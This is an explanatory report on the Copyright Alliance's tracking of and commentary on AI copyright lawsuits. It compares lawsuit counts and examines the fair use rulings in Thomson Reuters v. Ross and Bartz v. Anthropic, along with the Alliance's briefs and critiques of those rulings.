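# The Copyright Alliance's tracking of and commentary on AI copyright lawsuits

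## The Copyright Alliance and how it tracks AI lawsuits

The Copyright Alliance, founded in 2007, is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that argues for copyright owners before Congress, federal agencies and the courts. Its members include trade associations such as the Motion Picture Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Association of American Publishers, as well as individual writers, photographers and musicians, who join for free. Keith Kupferschmid is its chief executive. The group has tracked lawsuits against developers of generative AI since the first wave of suits, and has published commentary on the rulings.

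The Copyright Alliance has a stake in how the cases end because it wants AI developers to pay for permission before they train on protected works, and its members would collect the fees. Some of the plaintiffs have ties to the Alliance through the Motion Picture Association, to which Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. all belonged when they sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025. The Alliance has also filed briefs supporting Thomson Reuters against the legal research company Ross Intelligence and, in 2026, the plaintiffs suing OpenAI. When the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, Kupferschmid called it proof that “AI companies can afford to compensate copyright owners”. The Alliance repeated the remark in its annual review of January 2026, *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025*. It also helps people bring suits, and its *Blogs and Articles on Artificial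 Intelligence* includes an August 2025 guide for creators who want a law firm to sue an AI company.

### The law behind the cases

Almost all of the suits raise fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors, case by case and without a formula:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
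2. The nature of the copied work. A novel gets stronger protection than a compilation of facts.
3. How much the user took, or in the statute's words, which Copyhype (2026), a copyright blog, quotes, “the amount and substantiality of the portion used”.
4. Market harm, meaning the effect of the use on the existing or potential market for the copied work.

Under the first factor, judges ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original. The Supreme Court tightened that test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince, and Andy Warhol made a series of portraits from her picture. In 2016 Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to the publisher Condé Nast for a magazine about Prince. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Her photograph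 and Warhol's portrait served the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation's licence was commercial. A new style or message was not enough on its own. After *Warhol*, judges look at the particular use in dispute and weigh how much its purpose differs from the original's against its commercial nature.

This test is hard to apply to AI training because a developer copies whole works to build a product that may or may not compete with them. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in the New York litigation, OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers respond that the companies copied the works without a licence and made competing products.

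Every fair use ruling on AI training discussed below came at summary judgment, in which a judge can rule without a trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute. The Alliance takes part in AI cases mainly through amicus briefs, which are filed by people or groups who are not parties to a case but hope to persuade the court.

### What the Alliance publishes

The Copyright Alliance's AI court cases page lists the lawsuits and the current status of each. People can also subscribe to its AI Copyright Alerts to receive news.

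The monthly "Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories" are broader. Each issue appears early the following month, takes about 15 minutes to read, and groups the news by institution: the Copyright Office, the courts, Congress, the executive branch, the states, and foreign governments. AI suits are one topic among many, and in some months not the main one. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, Kim (2026) led with bills in Congress. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026*, Guo (2026) described a quieter month in which the courts were still busy with new AI suits. Rachel Kim, Courtney Guo and Keyerra Harfield have taken turns writing the recent issues.

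The Alliance has published a review of the lawsuits each January since 2024 and a mid-year review in the summers of 2024 and 2025. The reviews group the cases by type of plaintiff or defendant, explain the rulings, describe what to expect next, and contain most of the Alliance's opinion on the litigation. The Copyright Alliance's *Mid-Year Review* of August 2025 reported that about half of the active suits were proposed class actions, nearly all of them by authors against developers of language models, and that most cases were in two federal districts, Northern California and Southern New York.

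### One month: August 2026

The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* shows how detailed the monthly record is. It has six new suits:

| Filed | Plaintiff | Defendant | Claims besides direct infringement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Textbook authors (class action) | OpenAI, Microsoft | Vicarious infringement (Microsoft), contributory infringement, removal of copyright management information |
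| 17 August | Round Hill Music | Suno, Bright Data | Contributory infringement (Bright Data), circumvention, removal of copyright management information |
| 17 August | Round Hill Music | Anthropic | Circumvention, removal of copyright management information |
| 21 August | wikiHow | OpenAI | Secondary infringement, removal of copyright management information |
| 28 August | Sony Music Publishing, Warner Chappell Music | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, Benjamin Mann | Contributory infringement, removal of copyright management information |
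| 31 August | Gerencia 360 Music | Suno | Contributory infringement, circumvention, removal of copyright management information |

Suno makes a music generator, and Bright Data is a scraping firm. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and Mann is one of its co-founders; the music publishers accuse both men personally of contributing to infringement by torrenting (downloading through a file-sharing network). Contributory infringement means helping someone else infringe, and vicarious infringement means profiting from infringement that one had the power to stop. The term "secondary" covers both. Copyright management information is the label on a work, including the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use. Circumvention means breaking a technical lock, such as the measures a streaming site uses to prevent downloading.

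All six complaints add a claim about removed copyright management information. In its January review, the Alliance had identified circumvention claims over "stream ripping" (saving permanent copies from services that only stream) as a new strategy among musicians. By August, three of the six new suits included a circumvention claim of some kind, though the Alliance does not spell out either pattern.

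The same issue reports the withdrawal of two suits against Suno. Poseidon Wave Music dropped its May 2026 case on 3 August, and the licensing platform Jamendo dropped its June case ten days later. The Alliance gives no reason for either withdrawal.

*Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reported eight new AI suits for November, the latest month.

### Counting the suits

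The Alliance reports its totals of AI copyright lawsuits in round numbers. Its January 2026 review gives around 30 at the end of 2024 and over 70 a year later. Its mid-year review gives over 50 for August 2025, and its *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* gives 60. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) quotes the Alliance's figure of around 75 for the end of January 2026. The Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* puts the total at "well over 100".

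Readers can check the Copyright Alliance's tracking against an outside site, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, using its *Master List of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024), which the site's editors have kept updating, and its map of the cases, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026).

| Period | Alliance | ChatGPT Is Eating the World |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | about 30 | |
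| August 2025 | over 50 | 47 (12 August) |
| End of November 2025 | 60 | 63 (3 December), 65 (5 December) |
| January 2026 | over 70 (8 January) | 74 (15 January) |
| End of January 2026 | about 75 | 80 (7 February) |
| March 2026 | | 90 (10 March) |
| June 2026 | well over 100 | |
| August 2026 | | 139 (31 August) |

The two series show the same trend and remain close throughout. The site counted 74 new suits between 5 December 2025 and 31 August 2026, nearly two a week. If the editors treat November's eight suits as the Alliance does, their total is now at least 147, not counting any suits filed in September and October.

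The figures differ mainly because the two sides define an AI copyright suit differently. The site's editors count every filing, including suits that are later merged with others or withdrawn. They also define the field broadly. Their map includes publishers' suits against Anna's Archive and WeLib, which are shadow libraries (websites that distribute pirated books and articles), as well as shareholder suits at Adobe and Microsoft. They counted *Google v. SerpApi*, a dispute over data scraping, because it resembled another case already on the list. The Alliance uses a narrower definition in at least one case, since its June 2026 issue lists the WeLib suit under its own heading, apart from the new AI cases. In August 2025, however, the Alliance's figure was the higher one. It has not published a counting rule with its totals, so nobody can reconcile the two lists case by case.

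The number of live cases is even harder to determine. In August 2025 the Alliance put it at "somewhere closer to 30", after consolidations and a few settlements. The site's count that month was 44 pending suits, with only three voluntary dismissals subtracted. Most of the gap comes from consolidation, since a dozen suits before one judge can count as twelve or as one. The filing count therefore overstates the number of separate disputes, while the Alliance's lower figure understates the number of plaintiffs.

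The Alliance's individual entries largely match the site's map. Four of the six August suits appear there under recognisable names: both of Round Hill's, wikiHow's and Sony's. The Gerencia suit does not appear, but the plaintiff filed it on the day the map is dated. The textbook authors' suit is harder to match because the Alliance's entry gives no lead plaintiff. The Alliance does make small mistakes. Its mid-year review dates the fair use order in *Bartz v. Anthropic* to 24 June 2025, but its January review and the site's list both give 23 June.

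### Where the record stops and the advocacy starts

In the monthly issues, the Alliance mostly reports who sued whom, when, and on what claims, but some of its phrasing favours the plaintiffs. The August entries describe suits "over the unlicensed use" of songs or textbooks, as if it were settled that the developer copied the works and needed a licence. In a newly filed case, the copying is an allegation, and whether it required a licence is usually for the court to decide. Several entries in the June issue are more careful and introduce the same kind of claim with "alleging".

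The reviews mix reporting and opinion, sometimes within a paragraph. In its mid-year account of *Bartz*, the Alliance correctly separated the three acts that the judge assessed and gave the result on each. It then said that the court "glossed over the foremost fourth fair use factor", which is market effect, and "misinterpreted" *Warhol*. Calling that factor "foremost" is itself an opinion, because although the Supreme Court called it the most important factor in 1985, in 1994 it told judges to weigh all four together. On *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other fair use ruling of that week, the Alliance called the judge's discussion of market harm, which helped copyright owners, "very thoughtful". It called his treatment of pirated copies, which did not help them, "tremendously misguided and dangerous".

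A subtler problem appears in the January review, where the Alliance wrote that the settlements of 2025 “provide important precedent for the value of copyright claims”. That is fair as a remark about bargaining, since later plaintiffs will cite the amounts. But a settlement sets no legal precedent, and a reader new to the subject could easily think it does. The reviews are safe to use for dates, parties and outcomes, but their verdicts on a judge's reasoning need checking against the ruling.

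### The January 2026 forecast

In the same review, the Alliance used a chart of pending cases to name the four it expected to produce the next fair use decisions: *In re Google Generative AI*, *UMG v. Suno* (record labels against the music generator), *Concord v. Anthropic* (music publishers) and *In re Mosaic LLM* (book authors). It expected none of these decisions before summer 2026, and it acknowledged that cases could settle or be rescheduled.

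The Alliance was right to be cautious about timing. On 30 July 2026, Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three fair use rulings on AI training, all from 2025: *Ross*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The Alliance's August issue reports no new rulings of this kind. At the end of August, the site's map still included all four of the predicted cases and marked only one of the three record companies in *UMG v. Suno* as settled. The Alliance had also thought the *Ross* appeal would probably be decided in 2026. The Third Circuit heard it on 11 June, and the map still showed it as an appeal on 31 August.

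The choice of cases looks weaker, because it left out *In re OpenAI*, the suits against OpenAI and Microsoft that a judicial panel had brought together before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Elsewhere in the review, the Alliance did write that orders there could affect every case about language models and that talks might settle some of the claims. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that defends Meta, expected Stein's court to reach summary judgment in August 2026. Its *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* also listed three other cases where it expected motions that could end the case. The Google case is the only one on both the Alliance's list and Cleary Gottlieb's.

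That August date slipped too. In September the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported their request to move the end of briefing from 16 October to 6 November. On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs. By 11 November, according to Hendrix, he had not yet taken up the fair use question.

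## Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* led to the first US ruling on whether training an AI system is fair use, and later to the first appeals court ruling on the question. The Copyright Alliance commented on both decisions and filed a brief between them. The case is unusual among AI suits because Ross's product was a search tool that did not generate text, and because Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters, whose work it copied.

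### What Ross copied

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a subscription service for legal research. Nobody can own the text of a US judicial opinion, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of a point of law in the opinion, and index them by topic in the Key Number System. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the editors' guidelines in the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Editors should keep a headnote under 800 characters where possible and generally follow the language of the opinion they are summarizing, but the headnote must make sense to someone who has not read that opinion.

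Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a tool that lawyers could question in plain language. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content for training, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross also benefited from the work of Westlaw's editors in matching points of law to text.

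Ross's system learned from these graded examples which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question. When a customer typed in a question, the tool searched about ten million opinions and returned relevant passages, without showing any headnotes.

Ross ran advertisements comparing its tool with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm Stevens & Lee. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that Ross closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the suit.

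### Judge Bibas's ruling of February 2025

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge in Delaware, left most of the dispute to a jury in 2023. He postponed the trial after studying the materials more closely, and on 11 February 2025 he reversed himself on most points in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025).

Bibas first considered whether headnotes qualify for copyright. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a work only has to be created independently and show a minimal degree of creativity. Bibas compared an editor to a sculptor, who makes an original work by choosing how much marble to cut away. On this view, even a headnote that quotes an opinion word for word is original, because the editor chose those words out of many pages.

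Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes. Bibas reviewed 2,830 of them, comparing each one with the matching memo question and the underlying opinion. He found infringement of 2,243, where the question closely followed the headnote's wording rather than the opinion's. These were the clearest cases and about a tenth of the headnotes in dispute. He left the others for trial, along with whether some of the copyrights had expired.

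He then decided fair use on the four factors:

| Factor | Favoured | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Thomson Reuters | Ross used the headnotes commercially, to build a competing research tool |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Headnotes take judgement, but less creativity than a novel or a work of art |
| Amount used | Ross | No headnote reached the public |
| Market harm | Thomson Reuters | Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and did not disprove harm to a potential market for training data |

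Bibas gave the most weight to purpose and market harm, so Thomson Reuters won overall.

He found purpose the harder of the two. Ross argued that it had copied only at an intermediate step, turning headnotes into numerical data that customers never saw. Courts had excused intermediate copying in *Sega v. Accolade*, *Sony v. Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle*. Bibas distinguished those cases because they concerned computer code, which is largely functional, and because the companies had to copy it to make their own software work with it. Ross didn't need to copy the headnotes, since it could have written its own questions from the opinions or paid LegalEase to do so.

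On market harm, Bibas called two markets obvious: legal research platforms and a potential market for "data to train legal AIs". He thought it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had used the headnotes to train its own tools. He cautioned that "only non-generative AI is before me today."

### The Alliance's first response

The Copyright Alliance's *First of Its Kind Decision Finds AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, published on 12 February 2025, correctly reported who won each fair use factor. The Alliance praised Bibas for rejecting the intermediate-copying defence, which many AI companies also use, and for recognising a market for training data. It thought market harm could lead courts to side with copyright owners in the suits against generative AI companies.

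The Alliance disagreed with Bibas only on the two factors that Ross won. On the nature of the copyrighted work, it said he came close to the subjective judgement of creativity that *Warhol* warned against when he ranked headnotes below novels. But a judge cannot apply that factor without asking how creative the copied work is. The Alliance's appeal brief later accepted that such content "may not be personality-laden, individualistic expression".

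The Alliance's complaint about the amount used is weaker still. It wrote that Bibas "admits" that the "heart of the work" test favours Thomson Reuters, and then "inexplicably" rules for Ross. Bibas had said only that several thousand headnotes can amount to the heart of Westlaw, in answer to Ross's argument that it took a tiny share. He also explained his ruling for Ross, though the Alliance may reject the rule he applied. Following the *Google Books* decision, he considered how much of the copied material reached the public, and found that none did.

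The post also contains two factual mistakes. It reported copying of "nearly all the headnotes at issue", but Bibas had found copying for 79% of one batch and left most of the headnotes in dispute undecided. It also described the Key Number System as "copied from Westlaw", although Bibas had left open whether Ross used the system at all.

The Alliance's headline went further than the ruling. Bibas decided that one company could not rely on fair use when it copied a competitor's headnotes to train a non-generative search tool. The Alliance reported this as a finding that AI training in general is not fair use, and wrote near the end of its post that the decision "unequivocally holds" this. The post also noted that generative AI works differently and that fair use depends on the facts of each case, so only people who stopped at the headline would miss the ruling's limits.

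The Alliance also left out the word "legal" when it described the training market. Bibas wrote of an "obvious" market for data to train *legal* AIs, while the Alliance wrote of an obvious market for "using copyrighted material for AI training". Bibas used the broader phrase "AI training data" a few lines later, which gives the Alliance some support, but the case before him concerned only the legal research business. *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), a note by the law firm Skadden, is a better short guide. It says that the case did not concern generative AI, though some of the reasoning might persuade judges in cases that do.

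### The Alliance's appeal brief

Before trial, Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The Copyright Alliance (2025) filed its amicus brief supporting Thomson Reuters on 26 November 2025.

Most of the brief is about copyrightability. Many of the Alliance's members make works from material that nobody owns, and the law protects their selection, coordination and arrangement of it. The Alliance traced protection for headnotes to *Callaghan v. Myers* (1888), in which the Supreme Court upheld a publisher's copyright in volumes of Illinois opinions that included a reporter's own additions. It argued that Westlaw's editors make similar choices when they pick a passage, word a summary and fit it into the index. It said they have as much freedom as a biographer, who must stick to the facts of a life but can tell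 it in many ways. The Alliance warned that a win for Ross would endanger copyright protection for biographies, medical journals, photographs, car valuation guides and price lists for collectible coins.

That warning is overstated. Ross was challenging protection for individual headnotes. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* gives the question on appeal as whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" is copyrightable. A court could have ruled that it is not without affecting the protection for a coin guide, which covers the compiler's choices across the whole list. The Alliance's point about how editors word their summaries is a more direct answer to Ross.

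The Alliance then took on three fair use precedents that Ross relied on:

- In *Google Books*, Google scanned whole books so that people could search them and see short snippets. The Alliance argued that this helped readers find the books, while Ross built a rival to Westlaw.
- In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, an image search engine showed small, low-resolution copies of a photographer's pictures. Nobody would use these in place of the originals.
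- In *Google v. Oracle*, Google copied code that programmers use to call up functions. The Supreme Court stressed that software is functional in a way that books and films are not.

The distinction between helping people find a work and replacing it is sound, and it matches Bibas's reasoning. The Alliance overstated its other arguments. It objected that Ross's precedents involved "fundamentally different technology than generative AI", but Ross's own product was a search engine, like those of Google Books and Arriba, not generative AI. The Alliance also said that the Supreme Court had "expressly limited" *Google v. Oracle* to one kind of code. In the passage it cites, the Court said only that it was not changing its earlier fair use cases. Bibas had relied on *Google* for general points, including the rule that judges should consider the public benefits of copying.

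Finally, the Alliance argued that Ross had harmed a growing market for training licences, and cited OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and the *Financial Times*, none of which involved headnotes. The Alliance also called uses like Ross's "freely negotiable and licensable", although Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence.

RELX, which owns Westlaw's competitor LexisNexis, offered better evidence on originality. It reported that different companies write significantly different headnotes, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in 'Thomson Reuters v. Ross' Case*, a summary of the Alliance's own brief and those of its allies. RELX has its own headnotes to protect, but it also knows how editors write them.

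### The case for Ross

Ross's best argument on copyright concerned headnotes that repeat an opinion almost word for word. In its opening brief, quoted by Law360, Ross argued that Bibas's reasoning would let a publisher own a sentence copied from an opinion, even though nobody can own that sentence in the opinion itself. A group of legal research firms backed Ross in the *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), arguing that single headnotes lack originality and that the merger doctrine rules out protection. Merger applies when there are so few ways to express an idea that owning the words would mean owning the idea. A group of law professors similarly argued that the need for accuracy limits how an editor can phrase a headnote.

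On fair use, ROSS Intelligence (2025) told the Third Circuit that it had used 0.076% of Westlaw's more than 28 million headnotes and that its answers contained only quotations from judicial opinions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed in support of ROSS with library associations and the Internet Archive. Five law professors also filed in support, arguing that training is fair use. Tushnet (2025), one of the five, announced their filing in *A couple of Third Circuit amicus briefs*.

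On 7 April 2026, the Third Circuit decided *ASTM v. UpCodes*, about a company that publishes building codes online, including privately written technical standards that governments have adopted into law. At oral argument on 11 June, Ross's lawyer, Mr Davies, opened with this new precedent and told the judges that under *UpCodes* they should "summarily reverse" on fair use, according to the Third Circuit's transcript (2026). The comparison has some force, because both companies copied private text that helps people find out what the law is. But people need the exact words of an adopted standard to know their obligations, whereas a lawyer can read an opinion without its headnotes.

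Davies also argued that counting a lost training market as harm is circular, because any copyright owner could say that it would have licensed the disputed use. LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit, Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026) reports that the judges kept asking him how Ross's product differed from Westlaw for users. In *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, Ritti and Whitford (2026) thought these questions might mean that the court would address fair use directly.

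### The Third Circuit's decision

They were right. On 29 September 2026 a panel of Judges Restrepo, Montgomery-Reeves and Bove ruled for Thomson Reuters.

Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were copyrightable because the undisputed evidence showed a creative spark, and that Ross's use was not fair because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Her reasoning ties the purpose of the copying, under the first fair use factor, to the competition between the two products. In Brinsa's summary, the court cared less about the model than about "what the model was for".

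The decision has limits. Ross did not dispute on appeal that its contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for their copying. It also did not argue about the originality of the Key Number System, so the panel did not address that question. Like Bibas, Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, which she took to mean that it would not create new expression.

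The sharpest criticism came from the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that is separate from the Copyright Alliance and often opposes it. Its executive director, Dave Hansen, published *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) three days later, writing in the subtitle that the court "Gets Merger Wrong and Does a Disservice to Fair Use". Westlaw's own guidelines support the merger objection, because an editor who must be accurate, stay under 800 characters and generally follow the court's language has little room for original wording.

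Merger is a weaker objection to the 2,243 headnotes that Thomson Reuters won on. Bibas chose them because their wording differed from that of the opinions, so there was at least one other way to state each point, and RELX's evidence suggests there were several. Merger is a much stronger objection to Bibas's view that even a word-for-word quotation is original, though he did not find infringement of any headnote that quoted an opinion word for word.

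### Should generative AI companies worry?

On 8 October 2026 the Alliance published its reading of the appeal, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Less than a year earlier, while the appeal was pending, it had written that any decisions in the case "should not overly influence other AI infringement cases", though the same post urged judges in those cases to recognise training markets. The Alliance was more willing to generalise from the case after each Thomson Reuters win than while the outcome of the appeal was uncertain.

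The title is right in one important respect, because Ross lost even though its product never showed customers any of the text it had copied. An AI company therefore cannot count on winning just because its model produces no copies. Bibas found that the nature of the work favored Ross because headnotes are not very creative, so developers who trained on novels or songs may do worse on that factor.

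But Ross lost mainly because of facts that are missing from many of the generative AI suits. Ross sold the same service as Westlaw to the same customers. A general-purpose chatbot has many uses, and a judge would have to decide whether any of them is close enough to the purpose of a novel or a news article. Ross also already had the opinions and could easily have paid someone to write new questions. The developer of a large language model cannot commission replacements for millions of books, although it can try to license them.

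Thomson Reuters itself asked for a narrow ruling. Its lawyers wrote in the appeal brief, "This is not a generative AI case," according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The decision also binds few of the judges who will decide the other suits, because most of those suits are in California and New York, outside the Third Circuit.

A month after the ruling, Sag (2026), a supporter of Ross, argued in the New York litigation that training a language model is highly transformative and that judges should measure this by what the model produces under realistic conditions (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). *Ross* is hard to reconcile with that test if judges look only for copied text, because Ross's tool produced none and Ross still lost. The two are more consistent if Ross lost because its output replaced Westlaw's service, which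 is how Montgomery-Reeves described the competition. On that reading, the companies most at risk are those whose products do the same job as the works they copied. For general-purpose models, *Ross* casts doubt on one line of defence but does not settle the outcome.

The ruling is still open to challenge. Ross said in early October that it intended to go to the Supreme Court, according to *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court* (2026) on PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright news. On 7 October it asked the Third Circuit for more time, until 3 November, to seek a rehearing before the full court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). It then filed the petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd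 Circ. Told*. No ruling on the petition had been reported by early December. If the decision stands, the case returns to Delaware, where a jury may still have to decide which copyrights had expired and whether Ross infringed the remaining headnotes.

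## Bartz v. Anthropic and the $1.5 billion settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* produced the first US ruling on whether training generative AI is fair use, a question Judge Bibas had left open in *Ross*. Anthropic won on training but lost on its collection of pirated books, and within three months it agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. The Copyright Alliance criticized the training ruling, welcomed the piracy ruling, and later used the settlement to argue that AI companies can pay for what they copy.

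### What Anthropic did

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the shadow library Library Genesis, and in 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Dario Amodei had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books lawfully.

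Anthropic later grew wary of training on pirated books, but kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about training licences, let the conversations lapse, and instead bought millions of print books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Anthropic stored the scans and the pirated files in a central library, and engineers copied selections from it to train the models behind its chatbot, Claude.

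### Three uses, judged separately

Anthropic said that it had copied the books for a single purpose, training. Alsup disagreed and applied the four factors to three uses:

| Factor | Training | Scanning purchased books | Keeping pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount used | For | For | Against |
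| Market harm | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup called training transformative, "spectacularly so". The authors argued that the finished models had memorised their books, and he assumed this was true. But software between the models and the public filtered Claude's answers, and the authors did not allege that any user had received an infringing passage. If users had, he wrote, this would be a different case. He also assumed that Claude would lead to many competing books and that a market for training licences could develop, but he held that the Copyright Act does not protect authors against that competition or entitle them to that market.

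Scanning was fair use for a narrower reason. Anthropic owned the paper books, destroyed each one as it made the digital copy, and gave no copies to outsiders. The number of copies stayed the same, and Anthropic gained only shelf space and the ability to search the books.

Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use from training because Anthropic kept books even after deciding never to train on them. He reasoned that each pirated file replaced a copy Anthropic could have bought. Buying the same book later did not cancel the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He ordered a trial on the pirated copies.

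Alsup also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the book immediately and then deleted it. But he wrote that he "need not decide this case on that rule". The law firm Goodwin (2025) therefore treats the passage as dicta, meaning remarks not needed for the decision, and concludes that Alsup did not rule on training with pirated books. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) likewise describes the ruling as covering lawfully acquired works. The order's wording is broader, granting Anthropic summary judgment on "the training use" without separating the books by source, although some of the training sets came from pirated collections.

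Alsup had decided only that Anthropic could not keep a permanent, general-purpose library of pirated books, but the Alliance read the ruling more broadly. Its post of 26 June 2025, *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, concluded that taking training material from shadow libraries "is unequivocally not fair use". Kupferschmid called the decision "a mixed bag" in an interview with Law360, but he too thought it clearly barred companies from training on material from pirate sites.

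The same post says that every earlier fair use case Alsup distinguished involved a legitimate copy, but in one of them, *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, Google indexed images that other websites had pirated. Alsup distinguished that case because Google had copied the images incidentally while indexing the whole web, whereas for Anthropic "piracy was the point".

### The Alliance's case against the training ruling

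Techdirt, a technology policy blog, praised the order in *Judge Alsup* (2025) for charting "a somewhat nuanced path" through the law. On 24 July 2025, the Alliance's *Transformative Use Analysis in Bartz v. Anthropic AI Case Marred by Fatal Flaws* listed five "fatal" errors in the training ruling.

Its best objection is that Alsup never weighed the commercial nature of training against its new purpose, as *Warhol* requires. He acknowledged that Anthropic was "a commercial outfit" only when discussing the scanned books, where he said that commercial status was "indicative, not dispositive". He thought the purposes of training and of books were so different that training's commercial nature would probably not have changed his mind, but he should have explained why.

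The Alliance also argued that Alsup asked whether Claude's text resembled the authors' books when he should have asked whether people would use it for the same purpose. Alsup never quoted the Supreme Court's test, which asks whether a use supersedes the original or adds something new, but he did paraphrase it, writing that the models trained on books not to "replicate or supplant them" but to create something different. Lee (2025), a law professor, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Alsup was right about the purpose of training.

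This dispute depends on how a judge describes the use. Building a system that can write almost anything has a very different purpose from a novel, but a thriller it writes for a customer may serve the same purpose as one of Bartz's. *Warhol* supports the Alliance's position because the Court examined one specific use, a magazine licence. But the *Bartz* plaintiffs challenged only the training and pointed to no particular output. The Alliance accepted that training does not always have the same purpose as the original works.

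Two of the other "fatal" errors misdescribe the order:

- **Intermediate copying.** The Alliance said that Alsup should have recognised the rule in *Sega v. Accolade* that copying at an early stage can infringe even if the final product does not. Alsup quoted that rule and used it against Anthropic when he examined the library. The rule also doesn't decide whether the copying is fair, and in *Sega* the court held that it was.
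- **Justification.** The Alliance said that Alsup ignored whether Anthropic needed to copy these books. He discussed this under the third factor, where he cited *Warhol* and called it the authors' "stronger point". He reasoned that a model needs billions of words, and so hundreds of thousands of books even when most of the text comes from elsewhere. The Alliance conceded that Anthropic might pass this test, but wrote that "we simply do not know".

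The Alliance complained that Alsup spent only one page, or 3% of the order, on market harm from training, and that he ruled before the parties had finished gathering evidence. It also suggested that he required a licensing market to exist when an author creates a work, but the order contains no such requirement. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop but held that authors had no right to it, so more evidence of licensing deals would not have helped them.

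Alsup's reasoning can be criticised as circular. He held that owners cannot count lost fees for a fair use, but whether the use is fair depends partly on which losses count. The Alliance's rule is circular too, as Ross's lawyer argued in the Third Circuit. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* agrees with Alsup on licence fees and criticises the report that the Alliance cites against him. The facts in the order partly support the Alliance, because Alsup thought Turvey might have reached licensing agreements if he had kept talking to publishers.

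### Is training like human learning?

Alsup twice compared training with human learning. In discussing the purpose of the use, he wrote that charging people each time they reread a book, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing would be "unthinkable". On market harm, he said the authors' complaint was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing works.

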